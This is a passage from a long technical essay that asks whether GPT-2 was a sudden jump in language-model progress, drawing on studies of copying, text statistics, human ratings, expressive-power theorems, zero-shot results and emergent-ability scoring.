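GPT-2 copied on an even larger scale, and in several cases an entire generated passage of over 1,000 words was in its training data. Most of its output was original, however, and it coined words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". When McCoy and colleagues checked its new text by hand, they found that the grammar was usually correct, but the text fairly often had errors in meaning, such as contradicting itself.

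They also examined the trade-off between originality and quality, using how predictable the text was to a second language model as a rough measure of quality. Any change to the sampling that made text more original also made it less predictable. Both transformers managed this trade-off better than the LSTM did, but none of the three models trained on Wikipedia did as well as human text. With the best sampling settings, GPT-2 nearly matched human text, with a perplexity of 93.7 against 89.4 and a copying score of 4.41 against 4.47.

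This is the study's closest result to a sudden jump with GPT-2, but McCoy and colleagues doubt that the model's architecture or size caused it. GPT-2 is similar in design to their own transformer, and the smallest GPT-2, which is smaller than Transformer-XL, did about as well as the largest. They suggest that the cause was GPT-2's much larger training set, or that ordinary web pages are easier to imitate than carefully edited Wikipedia articles.

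### Larger models copy slightly more

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) repeated the analysis on Pythia, a family of eight transformers with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text, the Pile, is about thirty times the size of GPT-2's. The paper compared the models' text with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

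| New sequences of | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Pythia model | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Later human text | 5% | 98% | 100% |

Pythia was more original than people on short sequences and less original on long ones, the reverse of McCoy and colleagues' pattern. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the difference, but the methods also differed. McCoy and colleagues restricted sampling to the top 40 tokens, while the figures for Pythia come from unrestricted sampling. When Merrill and colleagues restricted sampling, Pythia became less original than the later human text on short sequences too.

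How original a model's text looks also depends on the human text it is compared with. McCoy and colleagues took their human text from the same collections as the training data, where duplicates are likely. Merrill and colleagues found that 13.6 percent of the held-out documents they checked in the Pile shared a 100-token passage with the training text. That much overlap makes any model look original by comparison, and Pythia was more original than the held-out text at every passage length.

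Merrill and colleagues also summarised copying in a single number. For each token, they measured the longest sequence ending at that token that also occurs in the training data, then averaged the lengths.

| Parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average matching length (tokens) | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The later human text averaged 4.7. Copying increased gradually with size, and nothing unusual happened near GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. Since every Pythia model is a transformer, these figures can't show whether the transformer changed anything.

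### Statistical patterns in long texts

In human writing, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. This pattern, called Zipf's law, also holds in text generated by language models. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) fitted the law to text from transformers, a convolutional network and an LSTM, and the exponents all fell between 1.198 and 1.206.

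That agreement means little, because even a text with its words in random order obeys Zipf's law. A harder test is whether words cluster in a model's text as they do in human writing, where "tiger", for example, appears many times in Wikipedia's article on tigers and rarely elsewhere.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Evaluating Computational Language Models with Scaling Properties of Natural Language*, measured this clustering with Taylor's law. They generated a million words from each model, cut the text into segments of equal length and counted every word in every segment. Each word then has an average count μ and a standard deviation σ, which are related by

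σ ∝ μ^ζ

If words were placed at random, ζ would be 0.5, and the count of a word 100 times as common as another would have a standard deviation 10 times as large. In WikiText-2, ζ is 0.62, which makes the standard deviation about 17 times as large. Human texts typically have a ζ between 0.55 and 0.65.

| Text | Model's perplexity | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | | 0.62 |
| WikiText-2, shuffled | | 0.50 |
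| Five-gram model with the best smoothing | 215 | 0.50 |
| Simple recurrent network | 165 | 0.50 |
| Basic LSTM | 113 | 0.52 |
| Quasi-recurrent network | 75 | 0.52 |
| Well-tuned LSTM of 2017 | 64 | 0.58 |
| The same LSTM with a cache | 50 | 0.59 |

The n-gram models showed no clustering, even with the best smoothing. Simple recurrent networks showed none either, but gated ones did, and the best of these came close to real text. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii concluded that only gated recurrent networks could reproduce this long memory. They did not test a transformer, so their conclusion applies only to the older designs.

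The result was weaker on Penn Treebank, whose articles are shorter. The original text has an exponent of 0.56, and the well-tuned LSTM reached only 0.51. A model can also get the right exponent without keeping to a coherent topic. In *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) noticed that the LSTM with a cache tended to repeat words locally, which produces clusters that lack such a topic.

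The same two researchers had judged LSTMs less favourably a year earlier. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reports that a multi-layer LSTM failed to reproduce the long-range pattern in the gaps between rare words. Lippi and colleagues used a larger training text and a different measure, and found that the long-range correlations in their LSTM's text were close to those in Dickens. Text from their Markov models resembled shuffled Dickens at every context length, as theory predicts for any model with a short fixed window.

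Training also affected the long-range correlation in the LSTM's text. When training traced errors back through only 10 characters, most of that correlation disappeared at normal temperatures. At 1,000 characters, it was much closer to the level in real text. The measured gap between Markov models and LSTMs therefore depended partly on training, and some older LSTMs may have had more potential than their samples suggested.

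Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov examined text written by GPT-2. They represented each word as a vector and measured how similar words tend to be at different distances. In books written by people, the similarity fell off slowly, as a power of the distance. For *Don Quixote* in English, a power law missed the measured values by 20 percent on average, while an exponential curve missed them by at least 44 percent. The similarity in GPT-2's text also followed a power law at long distances, but it fell at a very different rate than in literature. Their measure differs from those used for LSTMs, so we can't say whether GPT-2 did better than an LSTM would have.

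Text from much newer models still differs from human writing on measures like these. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared 100 long texts from each of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, with novels of similar length. The way the models' texts reused earlier sequences changed systematically with model size, while human writing was stable on average. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that machine and human text have almost the same distribution of single words, but machine text repeats longer phrases more often.

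If GPT-2 marked a jump in quality, it was still not when machine text began to match human text statistically. Older models split cleanly into two groups on only one pattern, according to whether they had gated memory. LSTMs, which have it, were already in the more human-like group before GPT-2 existed.

### What human readers thought

Shen and colleagues collected the most useful ratings of pre-transformer models. They took 400 sentences from the One Billion Word news dataset, kept the first eight words of each and had 24 models complete them. At least three of the 288 participants rated each sentence on a four-point scale from clearly unhuman to clearly human, without knowing who or what had written it. A model's score is the number of sentences rated clearly human divided by the number rated clearly unhuman.

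The last column below converts that ratio into the share of these clear verdicts that were "human".

| Writer | Perplexity | Score | Share judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram model | 112.2 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Five-gram model | 73.7 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Simple recurrent network | 45.7 | 2.08 | 68% |
| Best LSTM | 33.6 | 3.51 | 78% |
| Newspaper | | 7.95 | 89% |

Ratings generally improved as perplexity fell, but one large LSTM with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, below several models that predicted text less well.

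The best LSTM was less than halfway to human writing by the ratio, but 11 points short by the share, compared with 75 points for the trigram model. Neither is the correct scale, but the share left little room for a later model to improve on single sentences. Any leap that readers saw in GPT-2 must then have been mostly in longer passages, which Shen and colleagues did not test.

They fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to the human level, which corresponded to a perplexity of 12. From this they estimated that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research. Seventeen months later, Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 21.8 on One Billion Word, about two-fifths of the way from 33.6 to 12 on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because the test text and vocabulary were different.

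GPT-2 had a perplexity of 42.2 on One Billion Word. In Shen and colleagues' study, models with about that perplexity scored between 2 and 3, so by this measure GPT-2 should have written no better than a medium-sized LSTM. The comparison is unfair because GPT-2 had not trained on this dataset, but it shows that perplexity on shuffled news sentences is a poor guide to the quality of the paragraphs that impressed people in 2019.

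OpenAI's staged release let researchers study how readers reacted to text from GPT-2 models of different sizes. The company published the smallest model in February 2019, the next two in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave outside researchers access to study the risks. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models generally produced coherent text more reliably. But their partners at Cornell University found that increasing model size had diminishing returns in making the text harder for people to detect.

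Diminishing returns count against a sudden change at 1.5 billion parameters and fit a gradual improvement in readers' impressions with scale. They don't rule out a jump between the LSTMs of 2016 and even the smallest GPT-2. Shen and colleagues' ratings stop just before that gap, and the Cornell research starts just after it.

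## What theory says separates Markov chains, recurrent networks and transformers

GPT-2 is a very large Markov chain, as sceptics sometimes say to dismiss it, but so is an LSTM, so this description can't be used to judge whether anything changed between 2016 and 2019. Other mathematical results do separate n-gram models, recurrent networks and transformers. Most of them concern idealised networks or extremely long texts, so applying them to a model of GPT-2's size takes some care.

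### GPT-2 as a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. A language model with a limited context fits this definition if we treat all the text it can use as its current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small GPT-style network with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of three tokens. Its inputs can be one, two or three tokens long, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs. From 011 it can move only to 110 or 111, because the oldest token drops out when a new one arrives. The researchers gave the network all 14 inputs and recorded its predictions in a 14 × 14 table, which completely describes its behaviour.

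Their proof assumes only a finite vocabulary V and a maximum context K, so it holds for any architecture. The number of states is about V to the power K. For GPT-2 that is

50,257^1,024 ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴

Each state has 50,257 possible next tokens, so the full table would have about 5 × 10⁴⁸¹⁸ entries. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens. Its training text therefore contained almost none of the possible states, and it has far too few parameters to store a separate prediction for each. Even a full table of token pairs would have 2.5 billion entries, more than GPT-2 has parameters.

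An n-gram model fills in the rows of its table mostly from separate counts, while GPT-2 calculates every row from the same 1.5 billion parameters. When training improves its prediction for one context, the change carries over to similar contexts, including ones no one has ever written. The model is useful because of this sharing, which the phrase "just a Markov chain" leaves out.

LSTMs share parameters across contexts too, and they are also finite-state machines, because a computer stores their memory in a limited number of bits. The 2,048-unit LSTM that OpenAI compared with GPT-1 carried 4,096 numbers from one step to the next (2,048 in the hidden state and 2,048 in the memory cell). At 32 bits each, these numbers could take about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁷ combinations of values. That is far more states than GPT-2 has, so the number of states doesn't show which model is better.

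### How quickly dependence fades with distance

A more informative comparison is how much one symbol reveals about another some distance away. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured this with mutual information:

I(X, Y) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

The mutual information between two symbols is the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Lin and Tegmark proved that in a Markov chain the mutual information between symbols τ steps apart eventually shrinks in proportion to λ^(2τ), where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the chain. The theorem assumes that the chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Without those conditions the mutual information can level off at a constant, but it cannot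 follow a power law.

Suppose a chain has two symbols and repeats the previous one 90 percent of the time, so λ is 0.8. Each symbol then provides 0.53 bits of information about the next, 0.008 bits about the symbol ten steps later and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ bits about the symbol a hundred steps later.

Lin and Tegmark found that mutual information between characters in English and French text falls roughly as a power of the distance between them, much more slowly than in a Markov chain. Huitao Shen (2019), in *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, measured an exponent of about −0.3 in WikiText-2 for distances between 50 and 1,000 characters. At that rate, mutual information halves as the distance grows from 100 to 1,000 characters. In the Markov chain that Lin and Tegmark plot for comparison, it would shrink by a factor of more than 10⁶⁵ over the same range.

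They suggest that the nested structure of language may explain the power law. In a simple grammar where each symbol turns into q new ones, over and over, two symbols τ apart usually have a common ancestor about log_q τ levels up. The path between them through this ancestor has about 2 log_q τ links. If dependence fades exponentially along the path, it is proportional to

q^(−γ × 2 log_q τ) = τ^(−2γ)

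where γ sets how fast it fades per link. The result is a power law in the distance between the symbols.

GPT-2 is a Markov chain, so the theorem applies to it too, but only at distances much longer than its context. Lin and Tegmark accepted that a chain whose state includes the last thousand symbols could match natural text in theory, but ruled it out in practice because its table would need about 10⁶⁰² entries, even with an alphabet of four symbols. GPT-2 is a chain of this kind, but it computes its probabilities instead of storing them in a table.

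LSTMs are in a similar position. Lin and Tegmark extended their theorem to chains whose hidden states produce the visible symbols, which strictly speaking includes any LSTM with finite memory. Over a limited range, though, an LSTM can imitate a power law if some of its cells forget quickly and others slowly. Lin and Tegmark trained a three-layer LSTM on enwik8, and the mutual information in its generated text roughly followed a power law but was too low at long distances. A Markov model of letter pairs had about a thousand times as many parameters, but at separations of five or more characters its text had less than a fifth as much mutual information as the LSTM's.

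Shen's proof of exponential decay covers only linear recurrent networks with Gaussian outputs, so the evidence about LSTMs comes from experiments. When trained on WikiText-2, the largest word-level LSTM kept a power law up to about 150 characters, while transformers with three and five layers kept one up to about 500. GPT-2 had a long power-law tail at both 117 million and 1,542 million parameters, so the larger model had gained no new kind of long-range dependence. The comparison between LSTMs and transformers is not fully controlled, because training traced the LSTM's errors back through 50 tokens while the transformers could use 128. Shen also found that the long-range power law was missing from WikiText-2's validation text, which was used to choose which version of each model to keep.

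Mutual information between pairs of symbols may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (*L²M*, 2025) call Lin and Tegmark's argument misleading because a word often depends on many earlier words jointly. They used a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to estimate how much information the first half of a passage gives about the second half. This amount grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of the exponent range from about 0.5 to 0.95, so a passage 100 times as long would have about 10 to 80 times as much information shared between its halves.

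Chen and colleagues proved that what a model stores about the past must grow at least this fast for the model to handle increasingly long texts. A transformer meets this condition within its context because it keeps vectors for every token. A recurrent network of fixed size eventually fails it, but the proof doesn't show that an LSTM's memory was already too small for texts of the length GPT-2 handled.

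### Transformers can reproduce any n-gram model

An n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 tokens, and GPT-2 uses at most 1,024, so it is formally a 1,025-gram model. Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives exactly the same probability to every text. One construction uses a single layer with n − 1 attention heads, each attending to one of the preceding positions. Another uses n − 1 layers with one head each, and every layer copies information from the previous position.

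The proof assumes hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or sparse attention, which can give a position a weight of exactly zero. GPT-2's softmax can do neither. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that being able to ignore irrelevant tokens completely could be an advantage. Svete and Cotterell conjecture that softmax transformers can still approximate these models if texts have a finite average length.

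The transformers in this construction are also no more compact than the tables they replace. Their last vector needs an entry for every possible history, or 2.5 billion entries for a trigram model with GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas GPT-2's own vectors have 1,600. So although the theorem shows that these idealised transformers can represent any n-gram model, it doesn't explain why transformers are better.

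### Copying and recall

The clearest theoretical difference between recurrent networks and transformers is in copying. Suppose a network reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat it exactly. If its memory can take S different values, it can produce at most S different copies, while there are D^L equally likely strings. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, put this as

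probability of an error ≥ 1 − S ÷ D^L

This holds for any network with a fixed-size memory, however many parameters it has and however much computation it does at each step.

A transformer can look back at the string instead. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding the last n tokens it has written in the input and writing the token that came next. It goes wrong only if an n-token sequence occurs twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, the probability of that is below L² ÷ Dⁿ, which is less than 1 percent for 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet with n = 5. The width needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The proof uses a special way of marking positions, and it shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

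The limit on fixed memories matters little at GPT-2's scale. A random passage of 1,024 GPT-2 tokens contains about 16,000 bits, which would fit in 500 numbers of 32 bits each. OpenAI's 2,048-unit LSTM carried eight times as many numbers. Real text is also far more predictable than random tokens, so it takes fewer bits to store.

Jelassi and colleagues still found a large difference in practice. They trained several models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, and an LSTM with 40 million parameters didn't learn the task at all. A 300-letter string contains only about 1,410 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits. The LSTM had more than enough memory for that, so it must have failed because it didn't learn to use that memory during training. It was a quarter of the size of the other models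 because the researchers had trouble training larger LSTMs. It did learn to copy strings of up to 50 letters when trained on those, but its accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than that.

The order of the information matters a lot for recurrent networks. In another test, the models received a string and then a short sequence from it, and had to write what came after that sequence in the string. Recurrent networks did badly on strings longer than those they had trained on. When the short sequence came first, they had perfect accuracy even on longer strings, because they could check for the match as they processed the string and discard everything else. Jelassi and colleagues also mention a task on which LSTMs beat transformers, which requires tracking one small piece of information as it changes over a long sequence.

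Few texts require anyone to copy random letters, but ordinary prediction often involves a milder version of the task. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that comes to "Tim" again should expect "Rice". Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, call this associative recall. They looked for tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but not often in training. These made up 6.4 percent of tokens in the Pile and accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between transformers and designs without attention. These are some of their perplexities:

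| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

Hyena combines gates with convolutions, which mix words according to their distance from each other. Its cross-entropy on recall tokens is 0.84 higher than the transformer's. These tokens make up 6.4 percent of the total, so they add 0.054 to Hyena's average cross-entropy, which is the whole difference between the two models. On other tokens Hyena is slightly better than the transformer.

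Arora and colleagues proved that networks built from gates and convolutions must get wider as a text gets longer to recall several pairs from it, while a transformer can keep the same width. In their experiments, a transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. But the overall perplexity gap between the transformer and its closest competitor narrowed with size, from 2.14 points at about 70 million parameters to 0.35 at 360 million.

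This study included no LSTMs, so the 82 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the transformer's advantage in 2018 came from recall. LSTMs also made poor use of word order beyond about 50 tokens, which would affect more than exact recall.

### Some patterns take an exponentially larger recurrent network

One design may need to be much larger than another to do the same task. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that for certain sets of strings, the smallest recurrent network that can recognise them is exponentially larger than a transformer that can.

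Their strings contain long counts, of which a simple example is

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … # 1111 b #

To check such a string, the transformer compares the number at each # with the one at the previous # and tests whether it has gone up by one. It doesn't need to store the count, because the count is written in the string. Bergsträßer and colleagues arranged many of these sequences as the rows of a table to build transformers that accept only strings with at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, while the transformer's size grows only as a power of n. A finite-state machine that accepts only such long strings needs at least about 2^(2ⁿ) states. A recurrent network with B bits of memory has 2^B states, so B must be at least about 2ⁿ.

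An exponential gap appears only with extremely long strings. For n = 5, the shortest valid string has 4.3 billion symbols, far more than the 1,024 tokens in GPT-2's context. The proof requires the recurrent network to have only about 32 bits of memory, enough for a single ordinary number. For n = 10, the shortest string has about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, and the network needs about 1,024 bits, which is still tiny.

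The theorem also assumes that each attention head picks exactly one position, that all numbers have fixed precision, and that the network only accepts or rejects a string instead of giving it a probability. With fixed precision, recurrent networks can recognise strictly more sets of strings than transformers can. For example, a recurrent network needs only one bit of memory to recognise the set of strings that consist only of an even number of a's, which transformers cannot recognise under this assumption. So transformers are more compact on some tasks but not more powerful overall. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training would find these compact transformers.

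### Why a sharp theorem need not mean a sharp jump

These theorems describe what a network could do with ideal parameters. Training has to find those parameters from a limited amount of text, and the design that can do more in theory may not be the one that learns best. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained convolutional networks and transformers on an artificial language with a tree-like grammar. The convolutional networks improved faster with more data, because their local connections matched the structure of the grammar.

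Limited data also restricts how much context a model can learn to use. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, attribute this to sampling noise. Distant tokens are only weakly correlated, and in a small dataset chance coincidences obscure weak correlations. In one of their artificial languages, every symbol turns into two others in one of eight ways, and each rough doubling of the usable context takes 64 times as many training examples. A model that can connect tokens a thousand positions apart gains little from that ability until it has enough text to learn such connections. This fits the records on Penn Treebank, where transformers had under a million words to learn from and no clear advantage over LSTMs.

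The transformers' error on the artificial language fell in visible steps, one for each level of the grammar, so learning can be abrupt in principle. Real sentences vary in length and structure, which would probably blur such steps into a smooth curve. Cagnetta and Wyart found that the error on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles stopped falling at a training-set size that depended on context length, as their theory predicts.

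*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) later used two measurements of the text to predict how fast the error falls. These measurements are how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the improvement of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models as training data grew. This suggests that such models improve at a steady rate set largely by the text. Both designs are transformers, so the result doesn't show whether LSTMs would have improved at the same rate.

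Even a large advantage in recall barely shows in average scores. In Arora and colleagues' results, the transformer's overall perplexity was only 5 percent lower than Hyena's. On a chart of benchmark records, a drop of that size would look like an ordinary year's progress.

The theoretical boundary doesn't match the dates either. The copying theorem separates networks with a fixed memory from networks that can look back at stored text, and some language models could already look back before the transformer. Grave and colleagues' 2016 cache let an LSTM look up earlier text in much the same way as Jelassi and colleagues' two-layer transformer. None of these theorems separates GPT-2 from GPT-1, since both use attention throughout. The most relevant difference between the two models is that GPT-2's context was twice as long.

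## Whether abilities jumped while prediction improved smoothly

GPT-2's perplexity was at most a year or two ahead of the longer benchmark trends, and theory gives no reason to expect a break between GPT-1 and GPT-2. But the GPT-2 paper's main claim was that a language model could begin to do tasks nobody had trained it for. Such abilities could have appeared suddenly even if prediction improved smoothly.

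### GPT-2's results without task training

Radford and colleagues presented each task as a text to continue. For reading comprehension, they gave GPT-2 a document and a conversation about it, and took the continuation as its answer to the last question. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. For translation and factual questions, they started the text with a few worked examples.

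| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | Simple baseline | Strong system of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | F1 | 55 | | close to 89 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | accuracy | 70.7% | 50% (guessing) | about 64% |
| Summarising news | average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences) | 32.8 |
| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 | | 33.5 |
| English to French | BLEU | 5 | slightly over 5 (word-by-word substitution) | |
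| Factual questions | exact match | 4.1% | 1.0% (most common answer to each type of question) | 30 to 50% |

F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "Smith" scores 67 if the right answer is "John Smith". ROUGE measures overlap with summaries that people wrote.

GPT-2's most impressive score was in reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But it often relied on simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

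GPT-2's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but its score fell by 6.4 points without the "TL;DR:" hint, so a few characters of ordinary text changed what it did. The translation results surprised Radford and colleagues because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. They later found only 10 megabytes of French in the data, about a five-hundredth of what researchers usually used to train systems that learn translation without paired examples.

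Radford and colleagues report that performance rose steadily with model size across tasks, but question answering looks more like a threshold. The smallest model didn't beat a baseline that scored 1.0 percent, while GPT-2 scored 4.1 percent, answering 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest model. They remark that on question answering and translation, language models begin to beat trivial baselines only when they are large enough. But GPT-2's score was still low, and they considered its zero-shot performance far from usable in practice.

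### What earlier models could do

OpenAI had already looked for abilities of this kind in GPT-1. In the GPT-1 paper, Radford and colleagues used a different method for each of four tasks. To classify a film review, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For school exam questions, they chose the answer whose words had the highest average log probability. For pronoun puzzles, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared the probabilities of the rest of the sentence. For grammar, they accepted sentences whose average log probability was above a cut-off.

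GPT-1's scores on these tests rose steadily during pre-training. The researchers also tested an LSTM, whose scores fluctuated more, and they took this as a sign that the transformer's design helped. If this was the same small LSTM they compared with GPT-1 after fine-tuning, its size may explain part of the difference.

Zero-shot abilities did not begin with GPT-2. Its result on pronoun puzzles used a method that Trinh and Le had applied to language models in 2018. GPT-2 beat the previous record by 7 percentage points, or about 19 of the 273 puzzles. The bigger change was that GPT-2 wrote its own answers to several kinds of task, while GPT-1's zero-shot methods only had it choose between options, or accept or reject a sentence. This was a new way to use a language model, but most of the scores were still poor.

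### The argument about perplexity

Barnett's case for smooth progress, which rested mostly on Penn Treebank, led to an argument in 2021 about whether perplexity was worth tracking. Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score. He argued that a model at 0.80 bits per character might be useful, one at 0.90 largely useless and one at 0.95 a toy, but that nobody could have predicted this from the numbers. He suspected that the smooth curve was an average over hundreds or thousands of abilities, each with its own period of rapid improvement.

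Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, took the same side. He argued that a smooth trend in brain size over the last million years doesn't help us predict when humans will land on the moon, which is what we want to know.

Barnett answered that researchers actively study how perplexity relates to performance on tasks, and that he would be surprised to find many cases where perplexity changed smoothly and task performance jumped, though he allowed that arithmetic might be an exception. He also found it a little suspicious that the things said to jump were so hard to measure. Christiano said he was happy to predict benchmark scores or revenue instead of perplexity, and that people usually extrapolate the tasks they care about anyway. Both asked the other side to name a measurable quantity that would jump, so they could bet on it. Yudkowsky thought naming one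 was harder than it sounded, because the right milestone is often clear only afterwards.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone knows the level of perplexity at which an ability appears. Another participant in the discussion compared perplexity with the ratings of Go programs. If we know the rating of human professionals, we can estimate from a smooth trend in program ratings when programs will start to beat them. For most abilities, there was no known level of perplexity to use in the same way.

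Developers increase model size in large steps. GPT-3, for example, had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. An ability that improves gradually over a hundredfold range of sizes could therefore go from nearly absent to fairly good between two releases, which would look like a jump when plotted by release date.

### Chatbot ratings and perplexity

Barnett's example of a task measure that follows perplexity comes from a Google paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). It describes Meena, a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. People judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question matters because a bot that always replied "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time. The overall score is the average of the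 percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

Google researchers trained many versions of Meena with different numbers of layers, attention heads and training steps. Perplexity explained 93 percent of the variation in the overall score when people chatted freely with the model, and 94 percent on a fixed set of conversations. The relationship was nearly linear. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72 percent, compared with 86 percent for people.

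This is good evidence that people's ratings of a model can improve smoothly as its perplexity falls, but it covers a narrow range. Every point on the line is a version of one chatbot trained on the same data, and Adiwardana and colleagues didn't know whether the line would continue at lower perplexities. Shen and colleagues' 2017 study covered a wider range of designs, using ratings of sentence completions by n-gram models and LSTMs, and found a looser match between ratings and perplexity. Both studies also used short pieces of text, so they didn't test whether a model could keep a long answer free of mistakes.

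### Abilities that appear as models grow

The strongest support for Branwen's side came a year after the argument, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. The paper collects cases from several families of transformers, mostly tested with a few worked examples in the prompt. The last column below compares the thresholds for these abilities with the estimated 2.4 to 3.9 × 10²¹ operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

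| Ability | Model | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-2's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | about 0.03 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 3 to 5 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6 to 10 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80 to 130 |
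| Telling apart the meanings of a word | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 640 to 1,040 |

Only one of the 22 entries with a threshold in Wei and colleagues' list, eight-digit addition, has a threshold below GPT-2's compute. If these abilities did appear suddenly, almost all of them appeared in models larger than GPT-2. The list could miss earlier jumps, because the researchers tested models from 2020 to 2022 on tasks that were hard for those models. A task that GPT-2 was the first model to perform would probably have been too easy to include.

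Evidence from two families of DeepMind models bears directly on Barnett's claim. Wei and colleagues plotted the models' MMLU scores against their perplexity on WikiText-103. Scores stayed near chance as perplexity first improved, then rose as it improved further, so in these models they depended on perplexity, but not linearly. The curve had the same shape when scores were plotted against compute.

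The compute threshold for a task can vary between models, however. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in design may explain this.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if every one is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

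accuracy = p^L

Errors are not really independent, but the formula is close enough to show the effect. In the following example, each tenfold increase in size halves the cross-entropy per token. The probability of the right token is e raised to the negative of the cross-entropy.

| Parameters | Cross-entropy per token | Single token right | All 5 tokens right | All 10 tokens right | Average errors in 5 tokens |
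|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 29% | 0.6 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 54% | 0.3 |

The chance of getting a single token right rises with each increase in model size, but the chance of getting all ten tokens of an answer right looks close to zero until the model has 10 billion parameters. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden. On a 100-question test, a model that is right 0.7 percent of the time has about an even chance of scoring zero.

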